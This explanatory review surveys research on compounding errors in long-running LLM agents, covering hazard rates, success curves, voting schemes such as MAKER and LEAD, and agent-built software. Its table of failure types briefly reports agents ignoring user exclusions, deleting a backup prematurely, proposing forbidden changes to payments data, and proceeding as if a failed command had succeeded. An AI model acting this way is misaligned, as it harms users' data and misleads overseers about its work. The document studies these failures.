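Most of this rise came from the steps becoming harder. Some codes reappeared after 150 or 300 records, which can happen only late in a run, and the model missed 28 of 160 such repeats after step 200. For codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 records, it missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so its accuracy on these did not fall. The model also reported a new code as a duplicate once before step 200 and 39 times afterwards, when there were many more old codes to confuse it with.

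Self-conditioning cannot account for all of the rise. In runs with no earlier mistake of any kind, Serval counted 3 duplicate errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it. Eight errors are too few to measure the size of the increase.

Two changes to the context made the model's counts wrong. When a block of irrelevant text preceded every record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs on both machines, while its copying and adding showed no clear change. Separately, Serval raised one of the model's earlier counts by 10. Sixteen to 20 steps later, the count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs. This differs from self-conditioning as Sinha's team measured it, because the model made no new mistakes and kept adding one correctly from the wrong number.

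Larger models recognised duplicates better. After step 173, the hazard rate was 1.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion one and 0.05% for the 32-billion one. Six of the largest model's 20 runs had no error of any kind in 400 steps. If the hazard rate were constant, that would put it at about 0.3% per step, and one or two runs should have failed in the first 25 steps, but five did. Either a hazard rate that falls during a run or a mixture of easy and hard ledgers would produce this pattern. The pattern remained statistically significant under only the weaker of Serval's two corrections for multiple tests.

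### Success curves that fall faster than an exponential

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, kept the steps simple but scored only the whole output, which let them test stronger models at many lengths. Their tasks repeat one operation N times. A model had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in a short alphabet, add two N-digit numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum physics using a fixed table. In the letter task no position depends on any other, so if the model gets each letter right with probability p, the natural prediction for getting the whole string right is p^N.

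It was wrong for all 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than an exponential. Hou and colleagues described this with the curve

success rate = e^(−b · N · a^(N−1))

where b is the error rate at the shortest length and a is the factor by which each extra step raises the error rate of every step. If a is 1, the curve is exponential. The fitted values were between 1.003 and 1.10. With a at 1.01, the error rate per step is 2.7 times as high in a 100-step task as in a one-step task.

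Three other curves with two parameters fit the data about as well as this formula, and a Weibull curve had the best score for 14 of the 19 combinations. A Weibull curve falls faster than an exponential only if κ is above 1, whereas Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model on METR's tasks. For each combination, all four curves gave similar 50% horizons, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps across the combinations.

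A mixture of difficulties cannot explain these results, because it only makes a success curve shallower. Either the hazard rate rose during the output, or long strings were harder from the first letter. Hou and colleagues used the second explanation in their formula, where the error rate depends on the total length, but scores for whole outputs fit both explanations. They also offered a model from physics in which errors at different positions influence one another. This model produces a sharp drop only because each added position is taken to interact with all the others at full strength, and the drop disappears with the scaling that physicists normally use.

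*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) starts from a possible cause of errors. To produce each token, a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) takes a weighted combination of all the earlier tokens, a process called attention. In long addition, only a few digits matter at each step, so if the weights are slightly off, every irrelevant digit adds a little noise. Because there are only ten possible digits, these contributions can add up instead of canceling out, and the total noise then grows in proportion to the length c. The model writes a wrong token when the noise crosses a threshold.

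The output is correct if even its largest error stays below the threshold. With normally distributed noise, the probability of this is

success rate = P(χ² < q / (r·c²))

where χ² is the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables. The parameter r measures the amount of noise, and q is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens competing with the right one.

The researchers tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including list reversal, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning. The formula fit closely in nearly every case, and they report that p^n fit poorly. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. They suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths.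 When the prompt told the model to work digit by digit, the formula worked again.

A good fit is only weak support for the proposed cause. The formula fits equally well on average if the noise contributions are unrelated and the total grows with the square root of length. Raju and Netrapalli preferred proportional growth because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. These values vary a lot. On a task of repeated multiplication and addition, q was 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gives very different curves. Here are the success rates at multiples of the 50% horizon, with the gentlest and steepest of Hou and colleagues' fits for comparison:

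| Curve | Half the horizon | Twice the horizon | Four times the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 71% | 25% | 6% |
| Hou and colleagues, gentlest | 73% | 18% | 0.5% |
| Hou and colleagues, steepest | 89% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Raju and Netrapalli, q = 1 | 82% | 26% | 13% |
| Raju and Netrapalli, q = 14 | over 99.9% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

The curve for q = 1 starts flatter than an exponential but has a thicker tail, so anyone who read it as a survival curve would infer a hazard rate that rises and then falls.

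The exponential did better in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), which covers 10,664 runs by nine models, most of them small or old. The exponential fit best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. However, Mittal compared it only with a straight line and a sudden drop, so a gently rising hazard rate could have looked constant. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and Mittal inferred from this that the hazard rate rises. That inference fails because the averages include steps after the first error. If a model rarely recovers from an error, its average accuracy falls during a run even with a constant hazard rate.

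On one of Mittal's tasks, success does seem to fall faster with length than a constant failure rate would predict. The agent has to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to reveal each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of 8-link chains, so a constant failure rate would give about 75% on 16-link chains, but it succeeded on only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where a constant rate would give about 45%. Judging by the published rates, each model had only about 15 runs at each length, which is enough to trust the gap for Qwen2.5-72B but not the one for DeepSeek-V3.

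### The same steps inside a longer task

A steep success curve could mean that long tasks are harder from the start. If Raju and Netrapalli are right about noise, a longer input could cause this by adding irrelevant tokens before the model has produced any output. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) describes another possible cause. When one prompt contains k independent tasks, a model writes less reasoning for each of them. The amount is multiplied by about k^m, where m is negative and roughly the same whether a task needs much reasoning or little. If m were −0.5, each of four tasks would get half the reasoning it gets alone. Tasks that need long reasoning lose the most accuracy, probably because more of the reasoning on easier tasks is unnecessary.

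Zhao tested directly whether steps become harder when they belong to a longer task, using the repeated multiplication and addition task from Raju and Netrapalli. The model receives a starting number and two lists. It multiplies the number by the first entry of one list, adds the first entry of the other, and does the same to the result with the next entries, reporting every intermediate value. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, with the same starting number and entries. Under the prefix assumption, the model should get the first 24 steps right equally often in both.

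It did not. In the pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning, attempted 100 such tasks eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task went on to step 48. It did better with the short version on 65 of the 100 tasks and worse on 17. Zhao preregistered all four experiments, which means recording the plan and the main tests before collecting the data. Each used new tasks:

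| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Gap on the shared steps (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, pilot's settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
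| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave no readable answer in 69 of its 800 long runs, which accounts for some of its gap. Even if all 69 had been right on the shared steps, the gap would still be at least 22.8 points.

For Qwen3-8B with the recommended settings, the extra errors came mainly at the end of the shared part, with no difference over the first six steps. On steps 19 to 24, 1.8% of runs that were still correct went wrong if the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% if it continued to step 48. gpt-oss-20b already made more errors on long tasks well before the end of the shared part.

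### Why the longer version is harder

The long version differs from the short one in two ways, because the lists have more entries and the model has to report more values. To separate these, Zhao added versions that gave long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. Such a version needs an extra sentence of instruction, so Zhao also tested that sentence with short lists. Going from the short version to the long one then takes three changes, whose effects add up to the whole gap:

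| Change | Points lost, Qwen3-8B | Points lost, gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Doubling the length of the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for all the values, which removes the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists accounted for the largest part of the gap in both models: more than all of it in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than usually cause trouble with long contexts, and none of the added entries was relevant to the first 24 steps. Raju and Netrapalli's account of noise predicts this effect, but it is not the only explanation. The model also wrote 1.42 times as much with longer lists, so it may have had more trouble finding the right entry or more chances to make a mistake in its longer reasoning.

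Mittal attributed the decline in success to the number of steps rather than the length of the context, because success fell faster when the model saw a shortened history. But shortening a history can remove information the model needs, whereas Zhao's longer lists kept everything needed for the first 24 steps.

Less reasoning per step does not seem to explain the main result either. On the chained task, Qwen3-8B wrote 195 tokens per requested step in the long version and 144 in the short one. Zhao also tested independent sums, where tokens per step fell from 54 to 48 and accuracy on the shared steps fell by 3.6 points. These token totals include output other than reasoning, but for independent tasks they agree with *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*.

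The result violates the prefix assumption, so estimates based only on final outcomes can mislead. In the replication with recommended settings, the within-task shape k was 7.45 when estimated from final outcomes and 4.20 when estimated by following the 48-step runs themselves. The exact difference is unreliable because the estimator tends to overshoot. But when Zhao simulated tasks that obeyed the prefix assumption, only 1 of 240 trials showed as clear a separation in this direction.

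Zhao also found that the hazard rate rose within the long runs, using a check that does not compare tasks of different lengths. If the hazard rate on a task never rises, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. The average success rate was 49.5 percentage points below this minimum in the pilot, and 13.2 points below it in the equivalent check on gpt-oss-20b. Errors therefore built up faster in the second half than in the first on at least some of the tasks.

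Steps 25 to 48 were no harder in themselves, because when Zhao gave them to Qwen3-8B as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct value, the error rates returned to those of an ordinary 24-step task. The new task had shorter lists and left the model's earlier reasoning out of the context, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences reduced the errors.

### Constant, rising or falling

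These studies disagree about the shape of the hazard rate partly because they tested different kinds of step:

| Step error rate | Where it appeared | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant or nearly so | Copying and adding in Serval's ledger | No written reasoning; each record contains all that the step needs |
| Constant or nearly so | The largest models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* | No written reasoning; error-free history; up to 100 turns |
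| Rising during a run | Smaller models in the same study | No written reasoning; error-free history |
| Rising during a run | Duplicates in Serval's ledger | More codes to remember as the run goes on |
| Rising during a run, and higher in longer tasks | Zhao's chained arithmetic | Written reasoning; longer lists to search |
| Rising during a run or higher in longer tasks | Most curves in Hou and colleagues and Raju and Netrapalli | Scores for whole outputs only |

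The error rate seems to stay flat when a step depends on a small amount of nearby information, and to rise when the model has to find what it needs in a longer or growing text. If so, a constant hazard rate would fit routine work with a short context, and a rising one would fit work that has to stay consistent with many earlier decisions. Nobody has tested this rule across tasks, and the evidence for it comes mostly from small open models.

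None of the experiments clearly shows the falling hazard rate that Ord inferred from METR's data in February 2026. The closest evidence is the cluster of early failures in Serval's largest model. An agent on a real project may be at greatest risk of failing near the start, when it has to understand the request and choose an approach, and much safer once it has chosen well. This is the most likely source of a falling rate, but most of these tasks leave it out. The experiments supply the approach, make the steps alike and usually count any error as final.

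To find out whether real tasks behave differently, Zhao recommends that benchmarks also record whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint chosen in advance.

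## Evidence from long runs with checking and correction

Most experiments that score every step treat the first error as the end of the run. But an agent on a real project can often run its program, read the error message and change the code. If it finds and repairs most of its errors, it should finish far longer tasks than you would expect from its raw error rate. This has worked very well in a task where every step has its own check and the model's errors rarely repeat, but many tasks lack one of these conditions.

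### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed 1,048,575 steps without a mistake. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and the researchers used 20 disks. When asked to write out the whole solution, the reasoning models of 2025 usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed almost every time with more.

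MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the software passes to the next call. The prompt leaves out the earlier history, so the model has no growing text to search and no record of its own mistakes to imitate. When Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate on randomly chosen moves, it hardly changed as they added disks. The design therefore produces a nearly constant hazard rate.

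The system then reduces that rate by voting. For each move, it keeps asking the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that the model is right with probability p, that its answers are independent, and that there is only one wrong answer in the running. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This formula gives the following 50% horizons. A lead of one vote means accepting the first answer.

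| Step error rate | Steps with a lead of 1 | Steps with a lead of 2 | Steps with a lead of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.6 | 56 | about 510 |
| 1% | 69 | about 6,800 | about 670,000 |
| 0.1% | 693 | about 690,000 | about 690 million |

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the horizon by roughly one over the error rate, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of task length. With a 0.1% error rate, a lead of three is enough for a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of four would be enough for a billion steps. For a task of s steps, the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only slightly faster than s. The calls for each step can run in parallel, and the running time then grows only in proportion to s.

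This depends on voting after every step. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, almost none of the answers being voted on would be fully correct. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call.

For the full run they chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without extended reasoning. They had estimated each candidate's total cost from its price, answer length and error rate, and this choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. Each move needed a lead of three votes, so the run required at least 3.1 million answers. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, because few moves were still undecided after that.

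Voting is less effective when separate attempts fail on the same move, which happened in this run. In a test on 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in two separate attempts. Over the full million moves, however, the first two answers were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. In many of these cases, the model had become confused and either rambled or broke the required format. The error rate rose to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens. MAKER therefore discarded answers that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format, which removed some of the shared errors, although one move still took 18 rounds to decide.

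This was a single run, so it is weaker evidence of MAKER's reliability than the headline suggests. A million correct moves show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate after voting was below about one in 350,000. At that rate, the 50% horizon would be around 240,000 steps, although the researchers' calculation was much more favourable.

The task also suits the method unusually well because all the moves have the same form, everything the model needs fits in a short prompt, and software can check whether two answers match exactly. Most importantly, the prompt included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and they tested only execution. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, agents also voted on how to split the problem, and the researchers called the results promising. They leave open whether important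 real problems can be split this way, and whether finding the split would take too much computation.

### When most of the votes are wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried step-by-step voting on a puzzle with far fewer moves, and it failed on the larger versions. In Checkers Jumping, n red pieces and n blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and must swap sides by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini had the winning strategy in its prompt and made one move per call. Even with voting on every move, it could not reliably solve the puzzle beyond 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves.

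The model almost never made mistakes on most of these moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, usually from miscounting a long block of identical pieces when it wrote down the new position. Voting makes an error on such a move more likely. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer wins 77% of votes that require a lead of three. The mistake is then permanent, because each later call receives only the current position and can't check it against an earlier one.

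Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the attempts agree. If they disagree, the model forecasts the next eight moves, sometimes starting from the current position and sometimes from the one before it. The system discards forecasts that contradict a move it has already made and takes a vote among the rest. Each success rate below comes from 50 runs.

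| Model and pieces per side | Moves | Success with LEAD | Tokens per attempt, LEAD | Tokens per attempt, voting alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 100% | 3.8 million | 1.0 million |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 56% | 5.6 million | 1.3 million |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 76% | 7.0 million | 1.5 million |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 100% | 8.9 million | 1.6 million |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 80% | 43.5 million | 2.1 million |

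o4-mini did better with 13 pieces than with 12, so the particular hard steps in a puzzle seem to matter more than the number of moves. Combining forecasts from two starting positions was the most useful part of the method. Without it, o4-mini's success rate fell to 4% with 12 pieces and to zero with 13.

The cost for GPT-5.2 jumped at 17 pieces because Pushkin and Abbé drew 70 answers for every move. On some moves the model was so consistently wrong that all its attempts often agreed on the same mistake, which LEAD would have accepted. Drawing more answers made a false consensus less likely. An agent that relies on agreement with itself can thus miss its most persistent errors, or need many more attempts to catch them.

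A little history helped with the hard steps. On its worst move in the 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when the prompt started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. But in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, hiding all but the most recent turns reduced self-conditioning. The results are compatible because the harmful history there was full of mistakes, while LEAD keeps only forecasts that agree with the moves already made. Still, they suggest that MAKER's minimal prompts are not always the best choice. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so a vote among different models might get some of them right.

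### Checking only part of the work

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b carry out MD5, a long calculation in which nothing checks the central task. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code, called a digest, by scrambling four numbers over 64 rounds. A small change at any point should change the whole digest, so the model cannot guess the result or get close to it. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to copy the four numbers correctly from each call to the next.

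Of the 34 runs that produced a digest with the main provider, 21 (62%) were correct. If every call were equally likely to fail, that would imply an error rate of about 0.25% per call. But another 71 sessions with that provider produced no digest, because the model looped or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted a development run. Counting all of these as failures gives a success rate of 20%. The model's true success rate is probably between these two figures. With a second provider serving the same model, only 2 of 73 sessions produced a digest, and both were wrong.

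The failures clustered at certain points in the runs. Nearly half of the main provider's 71 unfinished sessions stopped within the first 24 calls. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which no successful run did. Many of the early failures involved the surrounding software. The model could keep track only if the software returned its earlier reasoning on every turn. Otherwise, it usually failed within 12 to 24 calls, and putting the same words in an ordinary message did not help. In a test that recorded only success or failure, this would have looked like a weakness of the model.

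In a harder version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic instead of the tools, with three tries and a majority vote for each operation. The vote removed almost all the arithmetic errors. Runs in which the first copy had passed on a wrong number still failed, even when Pai and Xian corrected every remaining arithmetic error. Checking one part of a job does not lower the risk of failure in the other parts, and here the unchecked part caused most of the failures. Pai and Xian report that each step takes between 2.5 and 13 seconds, depending on the connection. One digest therefore takes between 8 and 42 minutes.

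### Where ordinary agents break down

An agent working on a website or in a database sees the results of its actions, but it has to work out its own steps and notice its own mistakes. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied more than 3,100 runs of such tasks, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They made tasks longer by inserting extra necessary steps or by joining several short tasks into one.

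Success rates declined slowly as tasks grew slightly longer, then dropped sharply with further increases. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest level and 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rates at the same levels were 96%, 26%, 11% and 4%. A constant hazard rate would explain GPT-5-mini's first drop only if the second level contained about twelve times as much work as the first.

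These robot results provide little evidence about recovery, however, because the agent wrote its whole plan in advance and could not revise it. For the web and operating-system results, Wang and colleagues started only with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in every baseline attempt. This selection overstates the baseline success rate, so part of the later decline would have appeared even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

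The more useful result is a classification of what goes wrong. The first four types below also occur in short tasks, while the last three appear mainly in long ones.

| Type of failure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | The user excludes some files from a change, and the agent changes all of them |
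| False assumption | The agent writes database queries for a column that does not exist |
| Planning | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Forgetting | The user forbids changes to the payments data, and the agent later proposes one |
| Accumulated errors | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Memory limit | Facts about who owns which files drop out of the model's context |

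Planning and memory failures made up a larger share of failures as tasks grew longer. The exact shares deserve little weight, because a language model did most of the labelling and one run can have several types of failure. On a sample of 40 failed runs, two human experts agreed fairly well (0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between the model and one human annotator was higher, at 0.84.

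Many of these errors could have been corrected when they happened. In one web task, the agent found the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, but left the page without reporting it, saying it would do so after visiting another page. It had left the orders page in the same way earlier, and the run ended at the 60-step limit.

Newer models seem better at changing course after a failed action. For a 2025 METR paper, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, compared with only 2 for o1. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Because o1 could do more of the tasks, its failures probably came from harder ones. Both models are now old, and the comparison mainly shows that the way agents fail can change quickly.

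Recovery also depends on whether the agent learns of the error from outside. Chen and colleagues cite a well-known finding that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In another study they describe, GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest of the three models was right 94% of the time and corrected only 16.7%. After correction, about 5% of the strongest model's answers were wrong, compared with 25% of GPT-3.5's. One proposed explanation for the lower correction rate is that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and harder for it to detect. By the repair formula, correcting 16.7% of errors lengthens the horizon by only a fifth. Correction worked better in systems that compared several candidate answers or handled failures through explicit rules.

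Chen and colleagues conclude that the outcomes of long runs tend to be either "fine, or catastrophically derailed", as in the meltdowns in Vending-Bench. They take this as evidence against the simple model of compounding errors, but a constant hazard rate could also produce these two kinds of outcome. If an agent repairs nearly all its errors but very rarely makes one it cannot repair, each run goes well until such an error occurs and badly afterwards, even if the risk is the same at every moment. The times at which runs derail would show whether the risk is constant. Chen and colleagues say that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

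### Compilers, browsers and automatic tests

In early 2026, agents completed several software projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run) and the conversion of a large game to a new platform. The results were imperfect, but Cotra judged them better than most people had expected and better than a naive reading of the agents' time horizons would suggest. Cotra thought agents already had a time horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks like these.

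Such successes would be very unlikely if the agent had a constant hazard rate and a half-life of 12 hours, Cotra's figure for Claude Opus 4.6. On a project that would take a person 160 hours, or about a month of work, its predicted success rate would be one in 10,000. With a half-life of 66 hours, the top of the confidence interval, the rate would be 19%. METR's log-logistic curve, with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, gives 17%. The projects are therefore evidence against a 12-hour half-life combined with a constant hazard rate, but they are consistent with a longer half-life or a curve with a thicker tail.

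Even that conclusion is tentative, because people publicise the projects that work, so three successes could come from four attempts or from four hundred. A browser with some broken features can impress people even if a benchmark would count it as a failure. People may also have stepped in when the agents got stuck. To compare a demonstration with a benchmark result, one would need to know how many similar attempts failed, how much people helped and what defects remained.

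The kind of project may explain these long runs better than the shape of any curve does. A compiler is unusually easy to test, because there are many C programs whose correct behaviour is known. An agent can compile one, run it and compare the output. If a change breaks something, a test can reveal the fault within minutes, before more work depends on it. The errors that still threaten the project are the ones no test catches, and these may be a small fraction of the agent's errors.

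Tests can also turn a month-long project into a long series of short tasks, each of which the agent can retry if it fails. Each failing test gives the agent a task with a clear end, and the tests that already pass show whether it has broken earlier work. If a project has 20 parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all 20 right on the first try only 12% of the time. If tests show which parts failed, it needs to redo only those.

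Cotra argues that very long projects are easier to divide up than short ones. A person debugging one failing test has to keep the whole problem in mind, so several people could hardly share an hour of that work. A month-long project often benefits from a written design and from being split into pieces, and a project that would take one person years is almost always divided among a team. Many large software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the tasks.

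Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people with no view of the whole to carry it out might itself take two months. MAKER's designers left out this step when they put the strategy in the prompt. A compiler may be easier to split up than most projects, since the language already has a published definition and programmers have been building compilers for decades.

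Benchmarks count failures as well as successes, but they have few tasks this long. METR's suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably, so for most of the tasks it could solve, a single successful demonstration would have overstated its reliability. Cotra adds that the tasks in METR's suite are not very precisely specified, which may be why agents' measured horizons are shorter than the compiler and browser suggest.

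Tests can also pass work that is wrong. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, uses each project's tests to check agents' fixes for real problems reported in open-source software. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which researchers inspected the fixes that had passed by hand. In 33% of them the solution was already in the problem report or its comments, and another 31% passed only because the tests were too weak to show whether they were correct. Without these cases, one leading system's score fell from 12.5% to 4.0%. A separate study found that nearly 30% of passing fixes behaved differently from the fix a person had written.

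The systems in the first of these studies were far weaker than today's, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. But faults that pass the tests matter more on a long project than in a benchmark of separate fixes, because the agent treats the faulty work as finished and builds on it, much as a later call in Checkers Jumping accepts a position with a piece missing.

### Work that no program can check

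METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks relevant to AI research for which success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The update also found that capabilities continued to grow exponentially on some tasks.

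The report links this gap to training. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right and reward the model. Checking and rewarding answers this way is harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the report, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would require much more work.

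These results are not direct evidence about compounding errors. Rating an argument need not take long, so a model that does it badly probably lacks the skill rather than having accumulated mistakes over many steps. Whether specialists would use a design is also a demanding standard, and it does not measure how close the models came. But the results do matter for recovery, because a model that cannot tell a useful evaluation from a useless one will have trouble noticing that its own has gone wrong, and more time to revise may not help much.

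The compiler and the evaluation designs also show why the effect of length is hard to isolate in real work. The compiler would take a person much longer than many tasks that agents fail, but software can check it at nearly every stage. An evaluation could take less time to design, but its flaws may not appear until someone tries to use it. METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in subject and difficulty, and probably in how easily an agent can check its work. To separate these effects, researchers could give agents short and long versions of the same project, and let them run the tests in some attempts but not in others.

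## What the models imply about returns to capability

If errors compound over a long task, a small gain in reliability per step greatly increases the length of the tasks an agent can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues that because employers often pay people for their time, an agent's economic value may also depend on the length of the tasks it can finish. In that case, more spending on compute may be worthwhile even when scores on short tasks have almost stopped rising. The arithmetic of compounding is right, but it only converts error rates into task lengths and doesn't account for the cost of lowering the error rate.

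### When accuracy levels off

Sinha's team calculated how accurate each step must be for the 50% horizon to keep doubling. A horizon of one step requires 50% accuracy, and five successive doublings from there require 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before, so accuracy levels off while the horizon grows exponentially.

The reverse does not follow, because accuracy can also level off while the horizon stalls. In these invented examples, every series of models goes from 99% to 99.5% and then improves more slowly:

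| How the error rate falls | Accuracy per step in four generations | 50% horizon in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves each time | 99%, 99.5%, 99.75%, 99.88% | 69, 138, 277, 554 |
| To a half, a third and a quarter of its first value | 99%, 99.5%, 99.67%, 99.75% | 69, 138, 208, 277 |
| Approaches a floor | 99%, 99.5%, 99.58%, 99.6% | 69, 138, 165, 173 |

The final accuracies are within 0.3 percentage points of each other, a difference that would be hard to detect on a benchmark with a few hundred questions, but the final horizons differ more than threefold. Flat scores on short tasks therefore neither rule out nor indicate rapid progress on long ones.

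### From compute to task length

Suppose that the step error rate falls as a power of the compute C that a developer spends:

ε ∝ C^(−a)

The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so it grows as C^a. Doubling it takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. The exponents in this table are illustrative:

| Exponent a | Compute to double the horizon | Compute for ten times the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
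| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

When the exponent is above 1, each extra unit of compute adds more to the horizon than the last. When it is below 1, each unit adds less than the last, even though the horizon is still very sensitive to accuracy. A developer whose exponent is 0.1 therefore faces diminishing returns to compute despite compounding.

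Ord describes a "scaling paradox" in which models have improved quickly as companies spent more on compute, yet measures of accuracy respond very weakly to added compute. Under a power law, each additional nine of reliability multiplies the compute required by the same factor, so compute grows exponentially with the number of nines, whatever the exponent. The exponent determines the size of that factor. A few more nines may be feasible if the factor is 10, but even one is not if it is 10 billion.

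Few measurements of the exponent exist. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* covers too few model sizes to estimate one, and calls for research on how agents' horizons grow with scale. Serval's ledger experiment allows a rough calculation. Between the models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, the hazard rate for errors in recognising duplicates late in a run fell 26-fold, which gives an exponent of about 2.3 in model size. For errors of every kind, the hazard rate fell from roughly 1% per step to 0.3%, which gives an exponent of about 0.9. These figures come from about 20 runs per model on one artificial task, and the models may also differ in training. I would use them only as evidence that the exponent can differ greatly between kinds of error.

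Returns also depend on how developers use the compute. In the running-sum task, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even a few steps in one turn without written reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. Sinha's team found that taking a majority vote among parallel answers improved results only marginally.

METR's trend doesn't give the exponent, because it plots horizons against time rather than compute. *METR Time Horizons* converts a seven-month doubling time to growth of 3.3 times a year, and a doubling time of 3.5 months to 10 times a year. If compute had grown fourfold each year and nothing else had changed, those rates would imply exponents of 0.86 and 1.7. But training methods, data and the software around the models also improved, and they account for part of the growth.

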